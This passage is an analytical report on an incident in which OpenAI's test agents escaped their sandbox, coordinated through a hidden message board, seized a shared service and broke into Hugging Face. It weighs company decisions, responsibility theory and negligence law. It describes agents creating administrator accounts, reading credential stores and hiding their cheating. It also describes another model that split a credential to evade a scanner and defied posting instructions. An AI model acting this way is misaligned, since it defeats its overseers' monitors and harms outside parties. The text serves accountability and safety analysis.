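The claim about the board's existence is awkward because responders had identified the board eight days earlier. If it is true, the information did not get from the people who answered one security alert to the people in charge of the next. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), written after OpenAI executives spoke at the Black Hat security conference in early August, says that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July, whereas OpenAI's summary of 26 August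 calls the clearing of the board a side effect of the rebuild. The difference matters because a company that closes a message board on purpose must know that it exists. Fortune may have compressed what the executives told it.

The claim about significance is easier to believe. OpenAI explains that the agents' behavior did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incident. A security team that finds a break-in looks for the flaw and closes it, which works poorly against a model that will look for another. Specialists in model behavior were the people most likely to recognize this problem, but they may not have been involved.

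Even so, the leaders had enough reason, without knowing about the board, to keep the hacking test closed until somebody explained the agents' behavior. Their responders had found that agents in the test had taken over a shared service and given themselves a permanent account on it.

OpenAI can reply that it restarted the tests carefully. It removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the requests agents could make. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. These failures were evidence that the repair worked, but also that something was still trying to reach the outside. Agents reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the tests restarted.

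### Judging the decisions without hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in the 1970s. He gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces and told some of them how it had ended. They rated the ending they were given as more likely than people who had not been told did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

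The same thing can happen to anyone who reads the table above already knowing the outcome. *What happened OpenAI and HuggingFace*, a commentary written before OpenAI's report came out, calls the decision to carry on after the July rebuild an "utterly insane move". It was written with knowledge of the Hugging Face incident, which the people who restarted the tests did not have.

A reviewer can correct for this in part by listing only the information the decision-makers had at the time, then asking how often similar warnings had been false alarms. The second step is difficult here because OpenAI has not published a count of its false alarms. Staff accounts suggest that escapes were not rare. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee who told TIME that "models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them." Four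 people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran many tests at once, that these produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up, and that the system the tests ran on was not monitored by default.

These accounts help explain the June decision. If agents often probe their surroundings without consequence, another case looks routine. But the accounts also count against OpenAI, because a company that has seen many escapes has reason to expect another.

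The reviewer also has to compare the cost of stopping with the harm it might prevent. Suppose pausing a test costs $50,000, a break-in at another company would cost $10 million, and a pause would certainly prevent the break-in. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%, since 0.5% of $10 million is $50,000. A reviewer affected by hindsight might put that chance at 50% when a fair estimate on the day was 2%. The reviewer would still be right that the company should have paused, because 2% is also above the threshold. If a pause cost $500,000, the threshold would be 5%, and the same error would lead the reviewer to conclude wrongly that the company should have paused. Hindsight bias therefore matters most when stopping is expensive, and stopping one run of a test usually costs little.

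By this standard, the case for a halt in late May is weak. The team had seen one agent using the board and some instances of forbidden internet access, and OpenAI does not suggest that anyone had linked them to a plan to attack other systems. But if the team did not pass on what it had seen, that was the mistake, because reporting it widely would have taken almost no effort.

The decision of 27 June is harder to defend. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software, and it meant them to work separately and stay within their sandboxes. Responders had just confirmed that the agents were doing neither. Stopping would have delayed one evaluation. The responders may have had a good reason to let it run, perhaps because they believed the activity was part of the exercise, but OpenAI has not given one.

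The restart on 7 July was probably the worst of these decisions. The people responsible had the clearest evidence so far, and they had already stopped, so they only had to wait. Instead, they repaired the service and put the same kind of agent back to work on it without monitoring the agents' reasoning, which would have shown them what the agents were trying to do.

### The model that OpenAI did suspend

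OpenAI made a different choice about another internal model, which it had built to work alone for very long periods and which had disproved a mathematical conjecture. According to the company's account, which thezvi quotes, staff told the model to post the results of one experiment only on the messaging service Slack. The experiment's public instructions told participants to post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. On another task, a scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model, so the model split the credential into two pieces that the scanner would not recognise and rejoined them later.

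OpenAI suspended access to the model, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. It had done all this by about 20 July, when it published the account, so the work probably overlapped with the warnings about Artifactory.

People at the same company treated a sandbox escape as a reason to stop without knowing how the July test would turn out, which is useful evidence against the charge of hindsight. The case also suggests why others did not stop. Only a limited group was using the long-running model, and OpenAI was monitoring them, so staff could follow what the model did and why. ExploitGym had no comparable monitoring, and responders saw network traffic and altered accounts.

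thezvi praises the suspension but objects to the way it ended. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's bad actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. The model was still attempting them. In his view, OpenAI had become better at catching the attempts without removing the motive for making them, and a more capable model would eventually get past the monitors. OpenAI could answer that monitors which reliably interrupt a model do protect outsiders, whatever the model is inclined to do. That is a fair answer for as long as they remain reliable. It was not available on 7 July, when OpenAI had fixed Artifactory but had changed neither the model's behavior nor its own ability to watch it.

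### Who may stop a run, and what silence means

OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 entries in the company's credential store, took full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account.

If OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for severe alerts had applied on 19 July, and the alert had reached someone immediately, the runs would have paused at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the credentials.

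The change in the burden of proof matters more than the time limit. In June the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a run continues only if someone can justify it, and doubt is enough reason to pause. That suits a situation in which people have incomplete information and work more slowly than the agents.

But the rule might not have changed the June decision. OpenAI describes the rule as part of the system that monitors models' reasoning, while the June alert came from a network security tool. There was also little doubt to resolve, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real and judged it tolerable. The rule would have required a pause only if OpenAI had classed that activity as severe. In August the company was still working out its severity levels, which are meant to cover attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised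 coordination between runs.

If nobody answers an alert, the run continues unless the developer has arranged otherwise. OpenAI said in August that it was building a way to end tests automatically when the staff it had paged did not respond. In the long term, it wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision. During the September escape, an automatic stop failed and staff were unsure whether to expect one. Such uncertainty makes a failed stop worse, because people who expect an automatic stop may wait for it.

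A developer that decides to stop a system also needs a practical way to do so. OpenAI had connected its agents to Hugging Face by 20 July and had good reason to shut the prototype down. Staff reported all runs of that model family closed by 23 July, but the company was still ending training and use of the prototype on 25 July. On 29 July it closed a little-used copy that the first sweep had missed. OpenAI has since begun building a tool to find and halt tests across the company by type of workload, type of agent or test task.

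Authority to restart deserves as much attention as authority to stop. OpenAI does not identify who approved the restart on 7 July. It has promised to settle who can approve future restarts and who decides whether to notify outsiders. It would make sense to give the restart decision to someone whose own project is not waiting for the results.

Staff also have to be willing to use their authority. An employee who stops a test over a false alarm causes a visible delay and may have to explain it to annoyed colleagues. One who lets a test run will usually hear no more about it, because most warnings do not end in a break-in. A developer can correct this imbalance by treating mistaken stops as a normal part of the work and by protecting people who object to a decision.

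### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for the METR and Redwood Research investigators.

OpenAI says that each of the three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the company suspected them of leaking the internal designs of its models. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with an outside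 researcher to delete automatically. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* identifies the researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the July agents. It adds that the inquiry began after a September article about a design used in Astra that reportedly makes the model's reasoning harder for people to see.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says he never shared company secrets. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email in an inbox she had once needed access to and had not managed to get herself removed from. In an open letter, covered in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three deny being the source of the September article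 and say they coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Self-deleting messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them out of ordinary caution. OpenAI has a real interest in keeping its designs secret, and Anthropic also restricts access to its own. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's agreement to give METR staff "employee-like access" excludes model architectures. Nguyen and colleagues assume the researchers' version of events when they call the dismissals "telling". The concerns the three researchers say they raised were also mainly about new model designs and outside oversight, not the decision to keep ExploitGym running.

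The effect on other employees depends more on what they can learn from the case than on OpenAI's motive. If they do not know which act was forbidden, the safe course is to avoid outside evaluators and say less to colleagues. The researchers warn of this in their letter, and The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* quotes a research executive's reply in a memo to staff: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The executive also strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping outside evaluators inside the company. Such a general assurance is hard for staff to test. Without publishing any secrets, OpenAI could have given the three fired researchers written reasons and let someone independent of management check them. In a company where a sighting in May did not reach the people in charge in July, anything that makes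 staff more reluctant to talk is harmful.

### How long the people affected had to wait

An outsider harmed by an agent may wait to be told about it, either because the developer has not discovered what its agent did or because it knows and has not yet told anyone. Better monitoring shortens the first delay, but the second depends on when the developer decides to disclose.

Most of the delay in telling Hugging Face came from the time OpenAI took to link the break-in to its own agents. Agents broke in on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't find evidence that they were its own until 20 July. It told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI had also been quick to tell JFrog about the first flaw in Artifactory, doing so on 6 July, a day after it found the damage.

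OpenAI might have been able to warn Hugging Face earlier. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run found six users' access tokens exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository and a relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no link between this activity and the July intrusion, and does not say when it discovered the activity. If anyone at OpenAI knew by June, a short message would have let Hugging Face cancel the tokens and look for similar behavior.

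OpenAI announced its involvement in the intrusion on 21 July, but the decision of 27 June to let the test continue despite warnings became public only in the report of 26 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Carefully reconstructing the actions of thousands of agents could reasonably take those five weeks, but OpenAI could have disclosed sooner that staff had seen an alert and let the run continue, since that should have been in its own records. California's lawsuit, which counts at least 80 incidents, also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says its effort has been "extensive and transparent", and no court has tested either claim.

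There were delays both before and after OpenAI learned that its agents had accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agents accessed the portal on 18 June. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on when in August it found out, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

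A company may need some time to confirm what happened and find the right official to tell, but it can send a first notice before it has all the facts. Hugging Face did so three days after the intrusion ended, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Until OpenAI contacted the Australian government, officials who had not noticed the access had no reason to check their records for it.

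## Whether an AI system's autonomy reduces the company's responsibility

People at OpenAI selected the models and safeguards and decided when to restart the July test, but none of them chose to attack Hugging Face. Philosophers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether anyone is to blame when a machine does something its makers neither ordered nor expected.

### The responsibility gap

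Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the usual practice of blaming a machine's manufacturer or operator for the harm it does. This is fair when they can predict what the machine will do. An engineer writes the rules that a lift follows, so an engineer can answer for a lift that opens its doors between floors. A learning machine gets many of its rules from data, and as programmers moved from writing instructions to training neural networks, they gave up control step by step. In outline, the argument is:

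1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behavior.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict its behavior, even in principle, so they lack that control.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

Matthias called this a responsibility gap. He thought it unrealistic to expect people to give up such machines, and concluded that society would face cases that traditional ideas of responsibility could not cover. He did not mean this as a defence of manufacturers, and said in The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

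In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who should stand trial. The designers built it to make its own choices, and may have warned the army that some of those choices would be bad. The commanding officer sent it out but did not pick the target. The machine did, but nobody can punish a machine. In a passage quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), Sparrow accepted that an army could blame the officer anyway, but this would sometimes mean holding officers entirely responsible for actions they did not control.

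Sparrow then added the premise that killing in war is permissible only if somebody can answer for wrongful deaths, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons. A company that uses his argument as a defence has to address that conclusion, because if nobody could answer for what its system did, the company had a reason not to run it.

The third step of the argument is the least disputed. The magazine Undark (2026) points out that an AI agent can produce an apology or a plea not to be turned off, but cannot bear a penalty or repair the damage. OpenAI bore the loss when it abandoned the model that had escaped in September.

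### Taking a known risk

Matthias's critics have mostly attacked the second step, because a company may be unable to predict a particular act but still able to predict that something of the kind will happen. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of breaking out of its limits, independently of the others. Nobody can predict which agents will break out, or how, but the company should expect two breakouts on average, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. Like Aristotle's drunk man, the company takes a foreseeable risk if it goes ahead.

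Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning after their makers hand them over, but OpenAI was not training its models during the July test. Although the agents picked up ideas from one another's messages, the model behind them stayed the same, and OpenAI could first have studied its behavior in safer conditions.

This reply makes people responsible for taking the risk, which may be less than responsibility for the harmful act. If an officer sends out a weapon he knows to be unreliable and it kills prisoners, he was reckless, but he did not decide to kill them. Likewise, carelessly running agents that might hack somebody is a lesser wrong than hacking somebody on purpose. When an act looks deliberate but no person intended it, some of the blame that would normally go with it may belong to nobody, which Undark calls the "moral remainder problem". This does not reduce the company's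 responsibility for its own carelessness.

### Responsibility that comes with a role

Some philosophers would decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. In *Are robot weapons less responsible than child soldiers?*, Bryson (2014) would leave responsibility with the operators and commanders. She says that if robots do more of the operators' work, commanders will have fewer scapegoats.

In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed a formal arrangement they called "blank check" responsibility. A person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing but that agreement connects them to the act. In exchange, the person gets the prestige of the office.

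OpenAI's chief executive already has part of such a role, because he can accept remaining risks under the Preparedness Framework. But the framework does not specify what he must do if one of those risks leads to harm.

An advance agreement can oblige someone to pay, explain or resign, but it cannot make them guilty of something they did not do, so it only partly answers Sparrow's question about the war crime. If the agreement is purely voluntary, a company can also avoid responsibility by never signing one. Bryson's version is better in this respect because nobody can hold the role without the responsibility.

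### Meaningful human control

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what a system would have to be like for people to remain responsible for it. They called their answer meaningful human control, and it has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

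Neither condition requires a person to approve every action, so a machine that works alone for hours can meet both. A machine that waits for someone to press a button may still fail if that person does not understand what the button does.

OpenAI's July test failed the tracking condition, because the agents rarely stopped even when they recognised that the attack was wrong. It is less clear whether the test met the tracing condition, because knowledge of what the agents were doing was spread across several teams. If no one person understood the test well enough to answer for it, the company created that gap, since a developer can require a named person to understand a test before it begins.

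In a later paper, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four: gaps in culpability (who deserves blame), moral accountability (who can explain their reasons to the people affected), public accountability (who answers to public bodies) and active responsibility (who has to prevent harm). They criticise both those who dismiss the problem and those who expect a single legal or technical measure to solve it.

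Any responsibility gap left by the July intrusion was in culpability. OpenAI could still explain its decisions, answer to officials and change its tests, however independently its agents acted.

### Who gave the agents their freedom?

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, by Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), gives the responsibility gap a modern form. An agent has no freedom over its goal, which its user sets, but it does have freedom over the means, which the paper calls "solution autonomy". Because the means can be surprising, Reed and colleagues think it may become unworkable to regulate on the assumption that people can foresee and control the risks. They do not conclude that companies should escape responsibility. (Microsoft paid for the research.)

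Tech Policy Press' *When AI agents fail people ask the wrong question about why* separates a task, for which someone has specified the expected outcome, from a licence, for which nobody has. This distinction supports the case against the developer, because someone has to give the agent the freedom of a licence, and can give it less. ExploitGym mixed the two. OpenAI's instructions specified the outcome and limited the means, but the scorer checked only the outcome, so in practice the agents had something close to a licence.

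A California law, AB 316, stops companies from pleading in court that their AI caused the harm autonomously, which is the crudest form of the autonomy defence. Companies can still describe an incident in a way that draws attention away from their own decisions, and in 2026 the dispute was mainly about such descriptions.

### The case against "rogue" and "misaligned"

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the July agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". In their article and in a report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, they propose the term "AI model hazards", meaning "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards" for which a company can be accountable. Their argument has four parts:

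- A model has no intent, knowledge or agency of its own, and its outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans".
- OpenAI's decision-makers set the agents' goals and the limits on them.
- The company loosened some of its rules deliberately and carried on after warnings, and there is no evidence that the agents were beyond control.
- Investigators should therefore begin with the company's decisions. If they begin by asking why the model behaved as it did, the company can present the incident as new and unforeseeable.

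Others interpret the events similarly. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, finds significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. California's attorney general rejects "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

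The advice about where investigators should begin is good. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the METR and Redwood Research investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or the quality of the company's own inquiry. OpenAI's technical report does not supply this missing information. According to the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, the report contains essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. As a result, the public knows much more about why the agents attacked Hugging Face than about why staff let the test continue in June.

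The claim that outputs are simply the result of human decisions is harder to accept. People did choose the data, rewards, instructions and tools, but their choices can produce a result that none of them decided on. When Anthropic replayed the attack on a software project, for example, Mythos 5 attacked far more often than other models placed in the same situation, so the difference came from the models. Nguyen and colleagues could answer, correctly, that people trained those models too, but nobody at Anthropic decided to make a model that attacks software projects. Someone looking only for such a decision would not find out why Mythos 5 attacked.

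Their argument does not need such a strong claim. OpenAI can be held accountable if its decisions made the harm more likely and it had better options. This would be true even if the agents had intentions of their own, just as an employer can be at fault for failing to supervise an employee.

### The case for talking about misalignment

Researchers use "misalignment" to mean a tendency they can measure. In OpenAI's simulation of the July conditions, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the surrounding systems and Astra never did. When two models differ that much in the same test, a developer needs a word for the difference and has good reason to measure it before running either model.

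The tendency also helps explain why rebuilding Artifactory did not contain the agents for long. Repairing the faulty part did not stop them from looking for another way out.

Unlike an ordinary faulty component, an AI agent can try to hide its faults. In an article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI stress that the agents were trying to hide their cheating as well as to cheat. An agent that tries to make a false success look genuine can pass checks that would catch a worn brake, which does not perform better when inspected. A company that treats such an agent as an ordinary component will therefore choose the wrong checks.

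People can call an AI system autonomous without excusing the company. A former OpenAI safety worker, writing in DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, says that the agents understood their behavior was unsanctioned, but he also faults OpenAI for responding poorly to three alarms. He concludes that AI is not sentient but is not "simply a tool of its wielder" either. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, a commentary from the time, calls the incident a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure, on top of the misalignment".

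Misalignment may even increase a company's responsibility, because the company trained the model. Justin Cappos, a professor interviewed in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, says that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their developers train them not to. Developers who know this cannot treat such behavior as a surprise. The think tank IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* mentions media reports that somebody had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to an incident like this one. This evidence is second-hand, but if the reports are true, the misalignment was foreseeable. An inquiry that looked only at sandboxes and alerts would miss the role of training, and the company could close the matter by repairing those safeguards.

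### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides agree that OpenAI's safeguards were poor and that it should answer for them. Some of the remaining disagreement is only about terminology. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, complains that people who say "rogue" confuse autonomy with "faulty reward functions". Many misalignment researchers would agree that faulty rewards are a cause, and would call the resulting tendency misalignment.

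They also disagree about which cause matters more, and there may be no general answer. Suppose that a model tries to break its limits 500 times in 1,000 runs and one attempt in ten succeeds, resulting in 50 escapes. Better training that cuts the attempts to 50 would reduce the escapes to 5, and so would better containment that lets only one attempt in a hundred succeed. Each escape needs both an attempt and a weak barrier, so neither is the "real" cause. In July, OpenAI controlled both the training and the containment.

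The more serious disagreement is about preventing future incidents. If the July intrusion resulted from conventional failures, companies that properly apply conventional safeguards should be able to prevent most incidents like it. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI is wrong to believe its problem is "mostly prosaic". On this view, more capable models with the same tendencies will keep finding weaknesses that careful engineers have missed.

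The September escape fits both views, since the gap in OpenAI's filtering was a conventional failure but the agent had searched for it. Better evidence would come from taking models that strongly tend to escape and running them in well-built environments for a long time. Nguyen and colleagues would have the better argument if the models stayed inside, and their critics would if the models kept getting out by new methods.

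Investigators do not have to wait for that evidence, because a model's behavior can help them find the human decisions behind it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat a system's pursuit of goals as indirect evidence of what people intended, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safety design as evidence of how much care they took. In the July case, investigators would trace the agents' persistence to the training that had rewarded it, and the missing monitor to the choice of which runs to watch. This method keeps legal responsibility with people, as Nguyen and colleagues want, while still taking the model's behavior into account.

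An agent may pursue a goal that no person intended, which can lead people to attribute too much to the system. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that the contributions of people and machines can be impossible to separate, and that the law should then stop trying to separate them and make the enterprise pay. The problem is worst when a user and an agent shape a piece of work together. In July, the people who trained the models and the people who ran the test all worked for OpenAI, so an outsider did not need to separate their contributions to know which company to ask.

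### Three invented cases

The July intrusion involved weak safeguards, new methods and habits from training all at once. Hypothetical cases can isolate each factor and show whether blame, the duty to repair and the duty to explain always go together.

A company tests a model's hacking ability on machines with no network connection. Independent engineers have inspected the room, a monitor reads the model's reasoning, and a guard can cut the power. Agents running on the model get a signal out by a method no security researcher has described. The guard stops them four minutes after the first alarm, but they have already damaged a clinic's appointment system, and the repairs cost $200,000.

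Applying Nguyen and colleagues' approach would reveal no neglected safeguard here. Their critics would say that the model's tendency explains why it tried to get out, and would ask whether the company had measured that tendency and tried to reduce it. If the company did both, it deserves very little blame, because it took a small risk for a good reason and prepared for it well. Of the three cases, this one is the closest to a real responsibility gap.

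The company should still pay for the repairs. The clinic had no part in the test and gained nothing from it, so there is no reason it should bear the cost. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) compares advanced AI to dynamite. The law makes a blaster pay for damage from flying debris, however careful the blaster was.

If AI agents escape a test environment by a previously unknown method, the company running the test bears almost no blame. But its duty to explain is at its strongest, because other laboratories may be relying on similar environments. The company has to tell them how the agents got out. A laboratory that then runs the same test in the same kind of environment can no longer say that the method was unknown.

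In the loose test, another company runs 1,000 agents with refusals and classifiers turned off. The agents share a service that can reach the internet, and nobody is watching them. Some escape through a flaw that has had a patch available for months, and they damage the same clinic.

The company deserves blame, owes the clinic $200,000 and has to explain itself, regardless of the agents' autonomy. Even if only 1 agent in 500 were inclined to look for a way out, the company should have expected one to try, and it had left them one. Nguyen and colleagues' account is sufficient here, and calling the agents "rogue" would be misleading. If the clinic's own defences had stopped the attack, the company would have no damage to repair, but it would be equally to blame and would still owe the clinic a warning.

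California's description of the July intrusion resembles the loose test. According to the Los Angeles Times, the attorney general's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI stresses unknown flaws and a new kind of group behavior, which is closer to the sealed test. The flaws in Artifactory were unknown, but the case is much nearer to the loose test because OpenAI relied on that one service, the monitor was missing, and there had been earlier warnings.

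**The borrowed computers.** A third company trains a model on thousands of tasks, and the runs that use more computing power usually score higher. The model develops the aim of obtaining computing power whether or not the task needs it, though nobody gave it that aim. The company later uses the model for office work, with every safeguard on. A university has given the company an open account on its computers for a joint project. The model reserves $60,000 worth of time on them that it doesn't need, and the university's researchers lose a month of work.

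No barrier failed in this case, because the model had permission to use the account. Nguyen and colleagues could fairly criticize the lack of a spending limit, which would have capped the loss. But their premise that decision-makers set the goals is false here, and a limit would not have explained why the model kept making reservations. The idea of misalignment is most useful in a case like this, because it gives investigators a reason to examine the training.

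How much blame the company deserves depends on what it could have noticed. If its training records showed reservations rising each month and nobody looked, it was careless. If the best tests available would have found nothing, it deserves little blame, although it knew in general that models can learn unintended habits from their rewards. Either way, it should pay the university, which lent the computers for another purpose.

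The duty to explain is the hardest to fulfil in this case, because the company may not know why its model acquired the aim. It can list the reservations, but the university also needs to know whether the model will do the same thing again. The company would have to keep its training records and let someone competent examine them. Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body to do this, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The new body could compel documents and testimony, and the law would protect some confidential information. In July, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, the only outsiders who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

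## Legal fault: what the company should have known and done

In American law, someone who harms a stranger by accident usually has to pay only if they were careless. Lawyers call this negligence, and a plaintiff has to prove four elements:

- Duty: the defendant had to take reasonable care not to harm people like the plaintiff.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position.
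- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and it was a foreseeable kind of result.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss that the law recognises.

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, but going through the elements shows how a claim over the July intrusion would probably go.

Duty is the easiest element of negligence to establish in California. *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, summarises the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. The rule protects strangers as well as customers. However, OpenAI could object that Hugging Face lost only money, since California courts usually refuse negligence claims from strangers for purely financial losses. Hugging Face could answer that the agents interfered with its servers, so the cost of rebuilding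 them resulted from property damage.

Breach of duty would be the main dispute. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expected it to be hard to prove when he wrote *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* in the week that OpenAI identified the agents as its own. He thought Hugging Face's best argument was that OpenAI should not have relaxed the models' safeguards, but he doubted that relaxing them was unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew and what it stood to learn from the test. About a month later, OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen warnings in May, June and July. A plaintiff can now accept that OpenAI had good reason to lower the safeguards and instead challenge the decision to restart the tests on 7 July.

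Causation also depends on which decision the plaintiff challenges. If OpenAI had kept the tests closed, the agents could not have broken into Hugging Face on 11 July. Causation is harder to prove for the missing monitor, because the plaintiff would have to show that someone would have acted on its alarm in time. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the agents went from running code in one place to controlling machines across several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. An alarm that went off only once they were inside would have left little time to respond.

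### Weighing the cost of care against the risk

The best-known test for breach comes from a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. He reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

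Suppose a developer is about to test a model's hacking ability. Delaying the test to strengthen the isolation would cost $2 million. If agents escaped, they would cause $100 million in losses to other people. Nothing has gone wrong so far, and a well-informed engineer would put the chance of an escape at 0.5%. The expected loss is 0.5% of $100 million, or $0.5 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the developer is not negligent if it goes ahead.

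Then staff discover that agents in an earlier run took over a shared service. A fair estimate of the chance of an escape is now 5%, which makes the expected loss $5 million. Going ahead without the delay is now negligent, although the test, the model and the cost of waiting have not changed. It becomes negligent once the chance of an escape exceeds 2%, because the expected loss is then greater than the cost of the delay.

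This calculation assumes that the delay would remove the whole risk. If the delay only reduced the chance of an escape from 5% to 4%, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, which is less than the $2 million it would cost. A plaintiff therefore has to say what the company should have done with the extra time.

A company should take some precautions even before any warning, because they cost less than the harm they are expected to prevent. If a monitor cost $50,000 and halved the original 0.5% risk, it would save an expected $250,000, and the company would be negligent from the start if it left the monitor out. The same reasoning could apply to the monitor that was missing in July.

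The formula is hard to apply in practice. In July, nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance that agents would break into another company, and judges usually ask juries what a reasonably careful person would do, without asking them to apply the formula. The two sides may also disagree about the burden. A company might claim that a delay would cost it $20 million because a competitor would win its customers. That figure would raise the dividing line to 20%, and the warning in the example would make no difference. But most of what the company lost would go to the competitor, so the loss to society would be much smaller. A rule that counted the company's whole loss would require less care from companies that faced stronger competition.

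### How much did OpenAI have to foresee?

Negligence law generally requires that a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, but not the exact way it came about. For example, a landlord who leaves a staircase unlit can foresee that somebody will fall, and it is no defence that he could not have predicted who would fall or on which step. OpenAI's point that the flaws in Artifactory were unknown is relevant, but it does not settle whether the harm was foreseeable. The kind of harm was unauthorised access to somebody else's computers by agents that OpenAI was testing on their ability to gain such access.

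Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says OpenAI could still argue that agents had never done this to another company before, but he expects this argument to work only once. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". By his reasoning, if the agent had harmed anyone in the September escape, OpenAI would have found that much harder to defend than the July intrusion.

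Calo spoke before OpenAI published its technical report, and the same article describes the escape as something the developers had not anticipated. The report weakens that account, because the earlier warnings had given OpenAI precedents that the public did not know about. But those warnings all concerned OpenAI's own systems, and a lawyer for the company would stress the difference between an AI misbehaving on OpenAI's network and attacking a third party's.

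Agents had attacked outsiders before July. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language, and others on Australian government websites. These incidents came to light only after July. They help prove foreseeability if OpenAI knew of them when it restarted the tests, or if a reasonable developer would have looked and found them.

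### Industry custom

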